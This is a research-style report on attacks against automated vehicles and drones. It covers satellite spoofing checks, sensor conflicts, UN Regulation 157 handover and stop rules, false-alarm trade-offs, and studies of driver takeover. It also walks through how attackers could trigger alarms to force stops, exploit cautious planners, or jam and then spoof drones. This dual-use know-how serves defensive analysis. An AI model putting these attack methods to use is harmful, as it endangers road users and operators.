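With 16 drones in straight flight, the test detected the attack in 13% to 60% of 10-second periods, depending on the positions of the satellites. When the swarm turned and the receivers measured frequency very precisely, it detected the attack in every period. An earlier defence detected the attack in at most 5% of periods. The permitted false-alarm rate was 1 in 512 periods, or about one every 85 minutes. An attacker who knew the test and adjusted the transmitters could reduce the trace by no more than 1.8%. Even at a detection rate of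 13%, the chance of escaping detection for five minutes would be about 1.5% if the noise is independent from one period to the next. Park and Yoo assumed such noise in most of their simulations, but real receiver errors may persist across periods.

The result does not transfer easily to a single car. Two antennas 2 metres apart would measure a difference of only a tenth of a millimetre from a transmitter 5 kilometres away. Some attacks also don't need to last for minutes, since two seconds of hard braking can cause a crash.

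### When lidar and cameras disagree

Stereo cameras could expose the frustum attack because they calculate distance from the differences between two images. Their error grows with the square of the distance, so a camera accurate to 0.7 metres at 40 metres would be accurate only to about 11 metres at 160 metres. A false shift of 12 metres would be obvious at 40 metres but could pass a residual test at 160 metres.

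Spencer Hallyburton, who led the Duke study, told Butcher in 2022 that stereo cameras were the more reliable check. But he said "no software has been sufficiently validated" to decide whether the cameras' data agree with the lidar's, or what to do if they don't. He added that full protection would require several pairs of cameras around the car.

After detecting a disagreement between sensors, the system must still decide how the car should respond. Suppose the lidar measures another vehicle at 28 metres ahead and the stereo camera measures it at 40. If the system always uses the shorter distance, an attacker can make the car brake by adding false points. If it always uses the longer one, the car may brake too late for a real vehicle. Waiting for more readings could resolve the conflict, but at 100 kilometres per hour the car travels about 28 metres in one second.

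## How an alarm leads to a handover or a stop

An automated vehicle must respond to a suspect sensor while still moving, usually before anyone knows whether the cause is an attack, dirt or a loose plug. It has five basic options, and an attacker can exploit each of them.

| Response | When it makes sense | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | A single bad frame | Keep the interference short enough to pass for noise |
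| Slow down | The sensor works, but over a shorter range | Delay the vehicle and the traffic behind it |
| Continue on the other sensors | They cover the same area and work independently | Attack the sensors that remain |
| Request a takeover | A person is available, and the vehicle can keep driving for the moment | Interrupt the trip again and again |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | Nobody takes over, or the vehicle can no longer drive safely | Choose where the vehicle stops |

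Slowing down helps because a slower car needs less distance to stop. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, ties a car's top speed to the distance at which it can reliably detect objects ahead. The car needs a detection range of 90 metres to drive at 100 kilometres per hour and 60 metres to drive at 80. If jamming cut the range from 90 metres to 60, the car would have to slow to 80 kilometres per hour. But the car has to detect how much range it has lost, and slowing down does not correct a false position or remove a phantom object.

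Continuing on the other sensors causes the least disruption, but a car that has lost its front camera can't read the next traffic light.

### Rules for cars

If a Level 3 user ignores the takeover request, the car may stop automatically. The 2021 edition of SAE International's taxonomy, which has no legal force on its own, classifies this as a "failure mitigation strategy", separate from the driving automation.

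Regulation 157 makes the stop compulsory. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records (2020). The speed limit was originally 60 kilometres per hour, and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised it to 130. The system must constantly check itself for failures. If a failure affects its ability to meet the regulation's requirements, the system must immediately issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand".

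Suppose a car is travelling at 130 kilometres per hour when a check reports a faulty camera, and the driver does not respond:

- **At once.** The car displays the takeover request and adds a sound or a vibration. It keeps driving and may slow down, but it normally may not stop yet.
- **After 4 seconds at the latest.** The warning becomes more urgent and must include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a jerk of the brakes.
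- **After 10 seconds at the earliest.** The car switches on its hazard lights and begins to stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.
- **After the stop.** The automated system switches off, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

If the car keeps its speed for the full 10 seconds, it travels about 360 metres before it starts to brake. Stopping takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The car therefore drives itself for more than half a kilometre after detecting the fault, and needs enough trustworthy data to do so.

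A system approved for more than 60 kilometres per hour must be able to change lanes during the stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. It may do so only if no failure prevents a safe lane change. Interference with the side or rear sensors could therefore leave the car stopped in a traffic lane.

In a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. A single faulty sensor doesn't count as severe unless something else also makes driving unsafe. A car with enough redundancy might not need to request a takeover, because the regulation requires one only if the failure affects the system's ability to meet the rules. Designers can therefore keep one disturbed camera from stopping the car if the remaining sensors are good enough.

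### The UN rules for automated driving systems

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping, including lane changes. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two broader texts. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Neither text automatically applied to cars on the road in early December 2026.

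Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 lets countries recognise each other's approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object to No. 185. If no more than a fifth of them object, it counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day. That can't happen before the end of January 2027, although the forum's June vote is often called the adoption.

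The new rules distinguish between features that need a person as the fallback and features that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a feature that needs a person must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for a minimal risk condition.

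The rules are less specific than Regulation 157. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global regulation sets no measurable performance requirements and prescribes no technology. Both texts rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring after sale, and less on pass-fail tests, according to meeting reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The site's *ADS* (2026) records a June proposal that lists possible responses to a failure, including fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and the removal of functions. Manufacturers can therefore choose a milder response than a stop, but two approved cars may respond differently to the same interference.

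Governments are still discussing the details. Documents on GlobalAutoRegs show that in September 2026 the United Kingdom raised questions about the definition of the mitigated risk condition and about switching features off afterwards. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road-safety organisation proposed that a vehicle should abandon a handover and stop if the person isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out. If there is too little time for a handover, the vehicle should not attempt one. The United Kingdom also suggested rules for vehicles that don't receive expected remote support, which could happen if a jammer blocks the radio link.

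### How drones hold, return or land

A drone can often hold its position, return to its starting point or land where it is. Operators usually choose in advance which of these the autopilot should do if it loses the control link, can't determine its position or runs low on battery.

Holding position gives a short disturbance time to pass, but it drains the drone's battery and requires a reliable position estimate. Without one, the autopilot can keep the drone level and maintain its height, but the wind carries it along. In a wind of 5 metres per second, it could drift up to 300 metres in a minute.

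Returning to the starting point is a poor response to satellite spoofing, though it is a good response to a lost control link. If false signals make the drone's reported position 200 metres too far east, the drone will fly until that position matches its starting point and land 200 metres west of it. An attacker who changes the false position during the flight can steer the drone elsewhere. Landing immediately is safer when the drone can no longer rely on its reported position, unless it is above water, a road or a crowd.

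None of these responses works if the motion sensors are unusable, because all three depend on the stabilising loop that Jang and colleagues disrupted.

### False alarms and delayed ones

A designer has to decide how much evidence should trigger a response. If a check wrongly flags one camera frame in a million, a camera recording 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, will raise a false alarm about once every nine hours. A car with eight such cameras would have one roughly every 70 minutes. The covered-pixel check by Zhang and colleagues has a false-alarm rate of 2.7% on one sensor, which is 27,000 times as high.

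The system can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row. The table is based on a hypothetical check that wrongly flags one normal frame in a thousand. Under attack, the check flags 90% of frames if the interference is strong and 50% if it is weak. All errors are assumed to be independent.

| Suspicious frames required | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, strong interference | Average delay, weak interference |
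|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 seconds | 0.04 s | 0.07 s |
| 2 in a row | 9 hours | 0.08 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 in a row | About a year of non-stop driving | 0.12 s | 0.47 s |
| 10 in a row | Practically never | 0.62 s | 68 s |

Requiring three consecutive flagged frames before raising an alarm seems like a good compromise. It almost eliminates false alarms and still detects weak interference in 0.47 seconds on average, during which a car at 130 kilometres per hour travels 17 metres. With ten frames, the car would travel about 2.5 kilometres before the alarm, because a single unflagged frame restarts the count.

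Real errors are not independent, however. Low sun that makes one frame look suspicious will probably affect the next one too. Suppose such a disturbance starts once every thousand frames, and each suspicious frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another. A quarter of the disturbances then last at least three frames, and the camera raises 27 false alarms an hour instead of one a year. The designer has to measure how long ordinary disturbances last, because that is hard to infer from the error rate for single frames.

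A looser rule could raise the alarm when at least five of the last ten frames look suspicious. It would detect the weak interference within a third of a second in 62% of cases, and false alarms would remain extremely rare if the errors were independent. It can also detect intermittent interference, which the rule requiring ten suspicious frames in a row would often miss.

Even a good check will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. If a car met one attack in 100,000 hours of driving and had a false alarm every nine hours, it would have about 11,000 false alarms for each attack. The response therefore has to be acceptable when nothing is wrong. Braking hard at every alarm may cause more crashes than the attacks would.

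### When the alarm is the attack

A check that works gives an attacker a way to stop the vehicle. The attacker doesn't need to create a convincing car or pedestrian, because any interference that triggers the check is enough. The attacker's success rate is then the check's detection rate, which was about 97% of attacked frames for the covered-pixel check on one sensor.

Making a vehicle act on a false scene is much harder than triggering an alarm, because the error has to persist through every stage from detection to planning. An attacker who only wants an alarm can use stripes in random positions and doesn't need to know anything about the perception model. Contradictory sensor data would ruin a deception, but it helps trigger an alarm.

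The two attacks also have different effects under Regulation 157. An alarm leads to a warning, in most cases at least 10 more seconds of driving, and then a fairly gentle stop. If a phantom passes the checks, the car must treat it as a real obstacle and brake as hard as necessary. At 100 kilometres per hour, a stationary phantom less than about 77 metres ahead would require an emergency manoeuvre, which the regulation defines as braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. A driver behind has much less time to react to this braking than to a car slowing with its hazard lights on. Once the phantom disappears, the system continues to drive.

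A simple calculation can show when the check is worthwhile. Let *s* be the probability that undetected interference makes the vehicle do something dangerous, *D* the check's detection rate, *H*<sub>scene</sub> the harm from acting on the false scene and *H*<sub>stop</sub> the harm from a forced handover or stop. The average harm per attack is

without the check: *s* · *H*<sub>scene</sub>

with the check: (1 − *D*) · *s* · *H*<sub>scene</sub> + *D* · *H*<sub>stop</sub>

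The check reduces the harm if

*H*<sub>stop</sub> < *s* · *H*<sub>scene</sub>

This condition does not depend on the detection rate, which affects how much the check helps or hurts but not which of the two it does. If half of all undetected attacks would cause dangerous behaviour, the check helps only if a stop does less than half as much harm as the false scene. If crude interference would be dangerous only once in a hundred attempts, a stop must do less than a hundredth of the harm. A stop on a quiet street may meet this condition, but one in the fast lane of a motorway may not. Designers can therefore gain as much from making stops safer as from improving the check. The calculation leaves out false alarms and treats the number of attacks as fixed, although an easy way to stop cars might attract more attackers.

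In *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025) list threats that include overloading a lidar to force the car to stop. They also recommend slowing down or handing over to a prepared person as a safe response to an attack. They don't connect the two, though this response may protect the passengers while giving the attacker the very result they list as a threat. The team rated overloading a lidar at 2.5 and blinding one at 3.4, mainly because it considered blinding easier to reproduce and discover and likely to affect more users. These scores are the team's judgements, not test results, and the two attacks seem too similar to justify such a gap.

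Regulation 157 requires that electric and magnetic fields not impair the system. It accepts compliance with the UN's electromagnetic compatibility rules as proof, but such standards address accidental interference. A car could therefore pass the tests and still request a takeover when someone transmits at a frequency its camera is sensitive to.

Even a crude attack on a camera needs a transmitter close to it, so an attacker can force an alarm more easily by targeting radar or satellite navigation. A satellite-navigation jammer can also affect every vehicle in the area at once. If they all stopped when they lost the signal, one jammer could block a road. A car that can find its position from lidar and a map does not need to stop.

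The rules for restarting affect how long an attacker must transmit to keep a vehicle out of service. If the vehicle resumes its trip as soon as the readings return to normal, the attacker has to keep transmitting, which makes the transmitter easier to locate. If a technician has to restart the vehicle, a short burst is enough to take it out of service, as when Jin and colleagues shut down a lidar by triggering its fault protection. Automatic recovery is riskier after a real fault, because a loose connection may fail again a minute later. A reasonable compromise would be to resume at low speed after a self-test and require human approval if the alarm returns.

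### Making the planner stop

An attacker can also stop a vehicle without triggering an alarm, by exploiting an overly cautious planner. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) call this semantic denial of service, because the software keeps running normally but stops the vehicle. In their scenario, the attacker only places ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes, near the road, where they don't prevent a car from continuing safely.

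The testing tool PlanFuzz starts from rules about when a planner should not change its decision. For example, a box beside the road shouldn't stop a car whose lane is clear. PlanFuzz varies the objects' positions and properties, and uses the planner's internal conditions to estimate how close each attempt comes to causing an unnecessary stop. It found nine previously unknown weaknesses in three planners from open-source driving systems. Its developers reproduced some of them in simulations and with data recorded by a real vehicle.

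Such a weakness can arise if a planner requires a clearance of 1 metre from any stationary object. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres of space on each side. A box 10 centimetres outside the lane would be only 0.9 metres from the car, so the planner would stop the car, although it could easily pass the box or move over by 10 centimetres. Reducing the required clearance would solve this case but would also bring the car closer to a pedestrian at the kerb. Letting the planner move the car slightly sideways would be better.

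The objects in this study were real, and the sensors reported them correctly, so a consistency check would find nothing wrong. A radio attacker would need to create a phantom in a similar position. This might be easier than placing one in the middle of the lane, because some planners would react to a range of positions near the road. The phantom would probably not need to move either, whereas the distant one analysed by Zhang, Luo and colleagues had to approach the car's path. They list stalling, braking and changing lanes as possible results of radar spoofing, but only for systems in which radar alone determines what counts as an object. They also classify attacks that use physical objects against planners as dependent on the scene, so an attacker can't expect a box or a phantom to stop every passing car.

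### Forced handovers in the field

The studies of radio interference with cameras report no case in which injected imagery forced a vehicle to hand over control on a test track or public road. Most of them tested cameras on a bench, and the dashboard camera that Jiang and colleagues tested in a vehicle did not control it. A forced handover is plausible if one of the demonstrated attacks triggers a working check and the law requires a takeover request, but these experiments did not test the whole sequence.

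Official records might not reveal whether a radio-frequency attack caused a takeover request. Regulation 157 requires cars to store the time and cause of every request. The eight permitted causes include a system failure, an unplanned event and a driver who has left the seat, but not suspected interference. An attack would probably appear as a system failure. The recorded time only has to be accurate to within a second, and the required record contains no camera images. To identify an attack, investigators would also need data such as the raw frames, the readings of the covered pixels or the number of damaged image rows.

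In phantom braking, a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, usually without any check reporting a fault. This differs from a forced handover. In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking. These cars used driver assistance, so the driver was responsible throughout. Shadows, bridges and errors in the detection software can cause such braking, so a complaint is not evidence of an attack.

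The closest real-world parallels were apparently deliberate, but they used simpler methods than false images. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis, and the cars stood still until someone removed the cones. This shows that people will use a cautious fallback to stop vehicles if doing so is easy enough. In October 2018, 46 drones fell during a light show in Hong Kong, and the organisers blamed jamming of the satellite signals.

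Data from many vehicles could help separate attacks from faults. If the same car raises alarms in different places, it probably has a defective sensor, although it may also carry a hidden transmitter. If different cars raise alarms at the same place, the cause is more likely to be at that location. The time of day can help rule out low sun, and a radio measurement can show whether someone is transmitting. A manufacturer can make this comparison only if its cars report alarms that clear by themselves as well as those that end in a handover.

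## When a person takes control, in the vehicle or by radio link

A driver who takes over from an automated car can see the road through the windscreen, and radio interference can't corrupt this view. The view helps only if the driver looks up in time and understands what is wrong. A remote operator depends instead on the vehicle's sensors and radio link.

### How long drivers need

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, put 26 people in a driving simulator and had them either monitor the automated system or read a newspaper. With no hazard ahead and no time pressure, they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when prompted. Those reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the car travelled at 70 miles (113 kilometres) per hour and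 issued a request every 30 to 45 seconds. People who expect requests that often may react faster than someone who has been reading for an hour.

Drivers usually respond sooner when there is danger. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all of them done in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Responses tended to be faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert was audible or vibrating, and when drivers had already practised in the same experiment. They tended to be slower when drivers were holding a device or doing a task that required looking away. Age had no consistent effect. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it probably reflects when people chose to act rather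 than how fast they could.

Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that these are averages, and that individual drivers may have taken much longer. A car that gives drivers only the average time would leave the slowest ones without enough.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much warning a car should give. They divide this warning, the time budget, into two parts:

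time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the driver to steady the car and complete a manoeuvre. In the reviewed studies, the recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the takeover accounted for 2.65 seconds and the buffer for 6. Many experiments have used a budget of 7 seconds, but the review cites evidence that this is too short for distracted drivers. However, drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

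Liang and colleagues therefore recommend that the car predict how long its driver will need and adjust the warning. This works for a motorway exit, which the car can predict minutes in advance. Interference comes without that notice, and by the time a check detects it, the system may already be unable to drive safely. The car then has to give the driver time by slowing down or relying on its remaining sensors.

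The table shows how far a car travels at constant speed before the driver has control.

| Time | Source of the figure | Distance at 100 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s | Fastest response in the 26-person study | 53 m | 69 m |
| 2.72 s | Average in the meta-analysis | 76 m | 98 m |
| 7 s | Commonly tested time budget | 194 m | 253 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest response in the 26-person study | 714 m | 928 m |

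Under the UN rules for automated lane keeping, a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour can stop about 19 seconds after the takeover request if the driver doesn't respond. A driver who needed 25.7 seconds would find it already stopped, possibly in a traffic lane. The increasingly urgent warnings that the rules require would probably prompt most drivers to respond sooner.

### Hands, eyes and awareness

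Psychologists describe situation awareness in three steps: noticing what is around, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver can grip the wheel without doing any of these. Liang and colleagues report that the time people take to get physically ready hardly changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex, while the time until they deliberately steer or brake varies much more.

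In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) measured the steps separately on a test track. Of their 48 participants, 33 spent half an hour in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver controlled it from the back seat. The car then asked them to take over either 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach a stationary balloon car. The vehicle in front hid the balloon car from view until the last 3 seconds or so.

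On average, these drivers had a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds and switched off the automation after 4.4 seconds with the late request or 5.0 with the early one. They kept their eyes steadily on the road ahead only after 5.7 seconds with the late request and 9.3 with the early one. The longer delay after the early request doesn't necessarily mean they were less aware, since they had more time to look around first.

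All 33 participants avoided the obstacle. That is encouraging, and the test used a real car, but the participants worked for Volvo, had practised the handover and knew that a request could come at any time. Pipkorn and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which drivers supervised a nearly perfect assistance system for 30 minutes and then met a similar obstacle without warning. About a third crashed, and those drivers said they had expected the car to react. A driver whose car's sensors have been spoofed without triggering an alarm is in a similar position to the drivers in the earlier experiment.

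### How people respond to attacks

Aliebrahimi (2022), in *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, tested this in a simulator with 20 participants. They supervised a Level 2 car on four short drives, each with a different attack in the last minute. They did not know that the study was about security, and the car did not prompt them to take over.

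| Attack | Noticed it | Stopped the car |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light that blinded the driver and the sensors | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Stop sign altered with stickers | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Instrument panel that kept going dark | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Traffic lights that changed every 2 seconds | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Participants noticed the attack in 90% of the 80 drives but stopped in only 46%. In 42% they did nothing, and there were nine crashes. Seven people who noticed the flashing light let the car keep driving although they could not see the road. Aliebrahimi interprets this as excessive trust in the automation.

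The gap between noticing and acting comes partly from how the study defined a correct response. It treated a full stop as the safest reaction to every attack, but a flickering instrument panel did not affect the driving, so continuing was arguably reasonable. Excluding that attack, participants stopped in 62% of drives. The question about what they had noticed was multiple choice, so the options may have helped them remember.

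Other people may not recognise that the car has misread its surroundings. For *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) surveyed 100 American car owners online. Participants looked at pictures of an altered stop sign and of a road with a dirty-looking patch designed to confuse lane detection. They could see the alterations, but on average they leaned towards thinking that an automated car would cope.

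Each participant then watched one simulated drive of about 11 seconds. In one video, the car overshot the stop sign, yet almost all of the 57 viewers said it stopped there. In the other, it swerved into an oncoming truck. Most of the 43 viewers blamed the automated system, and some thought the patch was ice. Neither group generally believed an attack was the cause. The survey measured beliefs, not reactions at the wheel. Zhang, Chen and Xiong note that the sign's size and angle in the video may have made the alteration hard to see.

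However, a driver can brake in response to an attack without identifying it. A clear instruction may be more useful than a diagnosis, and 34 of the 43 people who saw the crash said they would have wanted an alert. In *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, Ban and Jeon showed such alerts to 45 people in a simulated Level 4 car. Those without another task pressed a pedal after 3.79 seconds on average, and those who were typing took about 4.6. Awareness differed much more, with people without a task scoring 84% on questions about the road and traffic and those who were typing scoring about 30%.

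In that experiment the attacks changed only the information on a screen, and the car drove normally throughout. The alerts also competed with the road for the driver's attention. Ban and Jeon cite another study in which some drivers stared at a ransomware message for more than 12 seconds, long enough for a car at 100 kilometres per hour to cover over 330 metres. *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, by Li, Gao and colleagues, reports preliminary results from a Level 3 simulator in which the benefit of explaining the attack seemed to depend on its type.

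Passengers in a robotaxi may have no controls to take over. Alam, Bryans and colleagues, in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, gave 50 people simulated rides along a 5-mile city route, one without an attack, one with a passive attack and one with an active attack. Trust fell after the passive attack, and the active one made people feel less safe and see more risk. The study used questionnaires about trust, safety and willingness to use the service, so it provides evidence about acceptance but doesn't show whether a passenger could prevent a crash.

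### When the driver and the safety systems conflict

Even an alert driver shares control with automatic systems. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, using openpilot, a Level 2 system that people can add to their own cars. In a simulator, they made the car ahead seem farther away than it was, distorted the curve that openpilot calculated for its steering, or did both. Without any safety mechanism, every run ended in an accident.

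They then added a simulated driver and two automatic mechanisms. The driver braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible danger. One mechanism blocked commands outside a permitted range, such as very hard braking. The other was emergency braking, which used either the falsified distance or data from an independent sensor. The table shows the share of accidents prevented.

| Mechanisms | False distance | False curve | Both |
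|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and braking on false data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, limits and braking on independent data | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| Braking on false data alone | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Braking on independent data alone | 100% | 41% | 42% |

The clearest result is that emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented every accident caused by a false distance, compared with 19% when it relied on the falsified data.

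In the last column, the driver did better alone than with help. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which had the highest priority and overrode the driver, although many of these accidents required steering. Braking can't be the whole explanation, because the rate had already fallen from 69% to 38% with the command limits alone, and adding emergency braking raised it to 50% or 52%. The limits may have blocked some of the driver's emergency manoeuvres, but the team did not separate the two effects by testing the driver with emergency braking and no limits.

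Oddly, the driver also coped better with both errors together than with either one alone. Each percentage comes from only about 120 runs of six traffic situations, and in one of those situations openpilot crashed in half of the runs without any attack. The driver followed fixed rules, and the team modelled the errors on printed patches and inserted them directly into the software's output. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about real roads or radio interference.

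Reaction time mattered most for steering. When the simulated driver reacted after 1 second instead of 2.5, the share of false-curve accidents prevented rose from 48% to 78%. This supports giving an attentive driver's steering priority over automatic systems that rely on a suspect sensor. A fixed priority ranking can't do this because it treats emergency braking the same whether or not its data is sound.

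### Remote operators

A remote operator who receives the same false sensor data as the vehicle's software may not draw the same conclusion. When stripes make a detector miss a car, a person looking at the image may still see the car and realise that the camera is faulty. False radar echoes or lidar points are more dangerous, because a display may show them as an ordinary object. The operator's screen should therefore mark data from any sensor that has failed a check, and show the raw images as well as the detected objects.

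Control by radio link adds the risk of delayed or frozen video. If pictures arrive a quarter of a second late, a car at 50 kilometres per hour is 3.5 metres farther on than the screen shows. If the picture freezes on an empty road, the operator may not notice at once. Time stamps can reveal both faults. Encryption and authentication, which confirms who sent the data, can stop an outsider from substituting false video, but they can't correct an image that was corrupted in the camera or prevent jamming.

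Links can also fail without an attacker. In August 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco, and the company said a music festival had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its connection to the cars. A jammer near a busy junction could have a similar effect. A vehicle that only needs advice can stop and wait, but one that a remote driver is steering must be able to stop on its own the moment the link fails.

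Even if the radio link works, there may not be enough operators. Suppose satellite interference makes 100 vehicles ask for help at once, and ten operators need a minute for each. The last vehicles wait nine minutes before anyone looks at them. A company that staffs only for isolated faults could therefore run out of operators during an attack that affects a whole district.

### Control and video links on drones

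A remotely piloted drone usually has a control link, which carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and a video link, which carries pictures back. With equal transmitters and a clear path, the ratio of a jammer's interference to the true signal at the receiver is

*J* / *S* = (*d*<sub>s</sub> / *d*<sub>j</sub>)²

where *d*<sub>s</sub> is the distance from the true transmitter to the receiver and *d*<sub>j</sub> the distance from the jammer. Suppose the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and a jammer is 500 metres beyond it. At the drone, the interference is 100 times as strong as the pilot's commands. At the pilot's receiver, it is slightly weaker than the drone's video signal, because the jammer is 5.5 kilometres away. A jammer near the target therefore disrupts the control link more easily, although video needs a higher data rate and usually tolerates less interference. Drones can resist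 jamming by hopping between frequencies or using directional antennas, but the advantage of a nearby jammer is hard to overcome.

An intruder may also watch the video. In December 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had intercepted live video from American Predator drones with software costing as little as $26, which was possible because the link was not encrypted. In 2016, The Intercept reported that British and American intelligence had watched video from Israeli drones for years from a base in Cyprus. Neither report described the use of false video.

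An attacker could in principle replace the pilot's video on a simple analogue link, where the receiver follows the strongest signal on its channel. The pilot might then steer by the wrong video while the drone's camera works normally. An authenticated digital link would reject the false video, so the attacker would have to jam the link instead.

### Pressure in both directions

Jammed links give designers a reason to let drones act without a pilot. In their 2023 report *Meatgrinder*, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and described dense Russian jamming along the front. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, so they need no radio link. Others use software that follows a target by camera after the pilot has selected it, so the drone can fly the last part of its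 route without a connection. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such autonomy raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

False sensor data pushes designers in the opposite direction, toward human control, because a person is the obvious safeguard when a drone's position or object detections are unreliable. But human control needs a working radio link, and the onboard autonomy that protects against losing that link needs reliable sensors, so each attack undermines the safeguard against the other.

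An attacker can jam a drone's communications to make it easier to misdirect with false satellite signals. Iran displayed a largely intact American surveillance drone in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that his side had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then used false satellite signals to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the Iranian account remains unconfirmed. His account is plausible if the drone was designed to respond to a lost link by flying home on satellite navigation alone.

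A safety calculation can easily underestimate how often a drone loses its link while its sensor data is false, because an attacker can cause both failures at once. If the failures were independent, a drone that loses its link on one flight in 100 and has seriously false sensor data on one in 1,000 would have both on one flight in 100,000. With an attacker, the position may be false on most flights where the link is jammed.

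A drone should therefore check its sensors more strictly after losing its link. It could use satellite positions only if they match its camera and motion sensors, and delay a flight home until they do. If they don't match, it could land on the spot using a height sensor and a downward camera. The operator may lose the drone, but landing prevents the attacker from choosing where it goes.

A car with a driver ready to take over is less vulnerable to the combined attack, because the driver's view and the steering wheel don't depend on a radio link. A driverless car must be able to reach a safe stop with its remaining sensors, even if its remote operator is unreachable.

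## What an attacker must know about the model

An attacker can jam a sensor, or feed it a false measurement that imitates a real event, without knowing anything about the perception model behind it. Knowledge of the model matters most for small disturbances tuned to the model's errors. An attacker can often learn enough for these by building a similar model or testing inputs on the real one.

### Four things a manufacturer can withhold

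A manufacturer can keep four parts of a perception system secret, and each denies an attacker something different.

| What the manufacturer withholds | What the attacker then lacks | How the attacker can partly make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The exact changes to an input that cause an error | Build a substitute model or query the real one |
| Software code | Alarm thresholds and the rules for fusion, tracking and fallback | Watch how a purchased vehicle reacts |
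| Sensor hardware design | Vulnerable frequencies, timing and scan patterns | Buy the same sensor and measure it |
| Training data | Material for a close substitute, and clues to what the model has rarely seen | Use public driving recordings |

A model is usually called closed when its weights and code are secret, but a radio attacker depends more on knowing the hardware. Jiang, Long and colleagues note that deliberate interference attacks are often highly specific to one device, because the wiring determines which signals get in. The weights do not reveal the frequencies of those signals, so keeping the weights secret does not protect that information. An open model behind an unfamiliar camera could therefore be harder to attack by radio than a closed model behind a camera that anyone can buy.

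Withholding source code also hides less than it seems to, since Shen and colleagues found the weakness in Apollo's fusion software without it.

### Attacks that work without the model

An attacker can deceive the system at the level of the measurement, the extracted features or the final inference, and needs different knowledge for each. At the measurement level, Kortz and colleagues knew the victim's Wi-Fi hardware and the positions of its devices, but not how the software interpreted the signal. They point out that earlier attacks with radio reflectors imitated a single feature, such as a frequency shift, so the attacker had to know which feature the victim used. At the inference level, an attacker needs the model itself or a good substitute to tune a small disturbance that makes the model commit a chosen mistake.

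Crude interference needs neither. In the simulation by Liao and colleagues, coloured stripes that were not tuned to a particular model degraded the three driving models almost equally. *AD²* also includes such stripes among the attacks on end-to-end driving systems that require no access to the model.

Knowing the type of detector would still help an attacker choose a more harmful pattern. The rainbow-coloured bands that impaired four YOLO detectors in bench tests barely affected Faster R-CNN.

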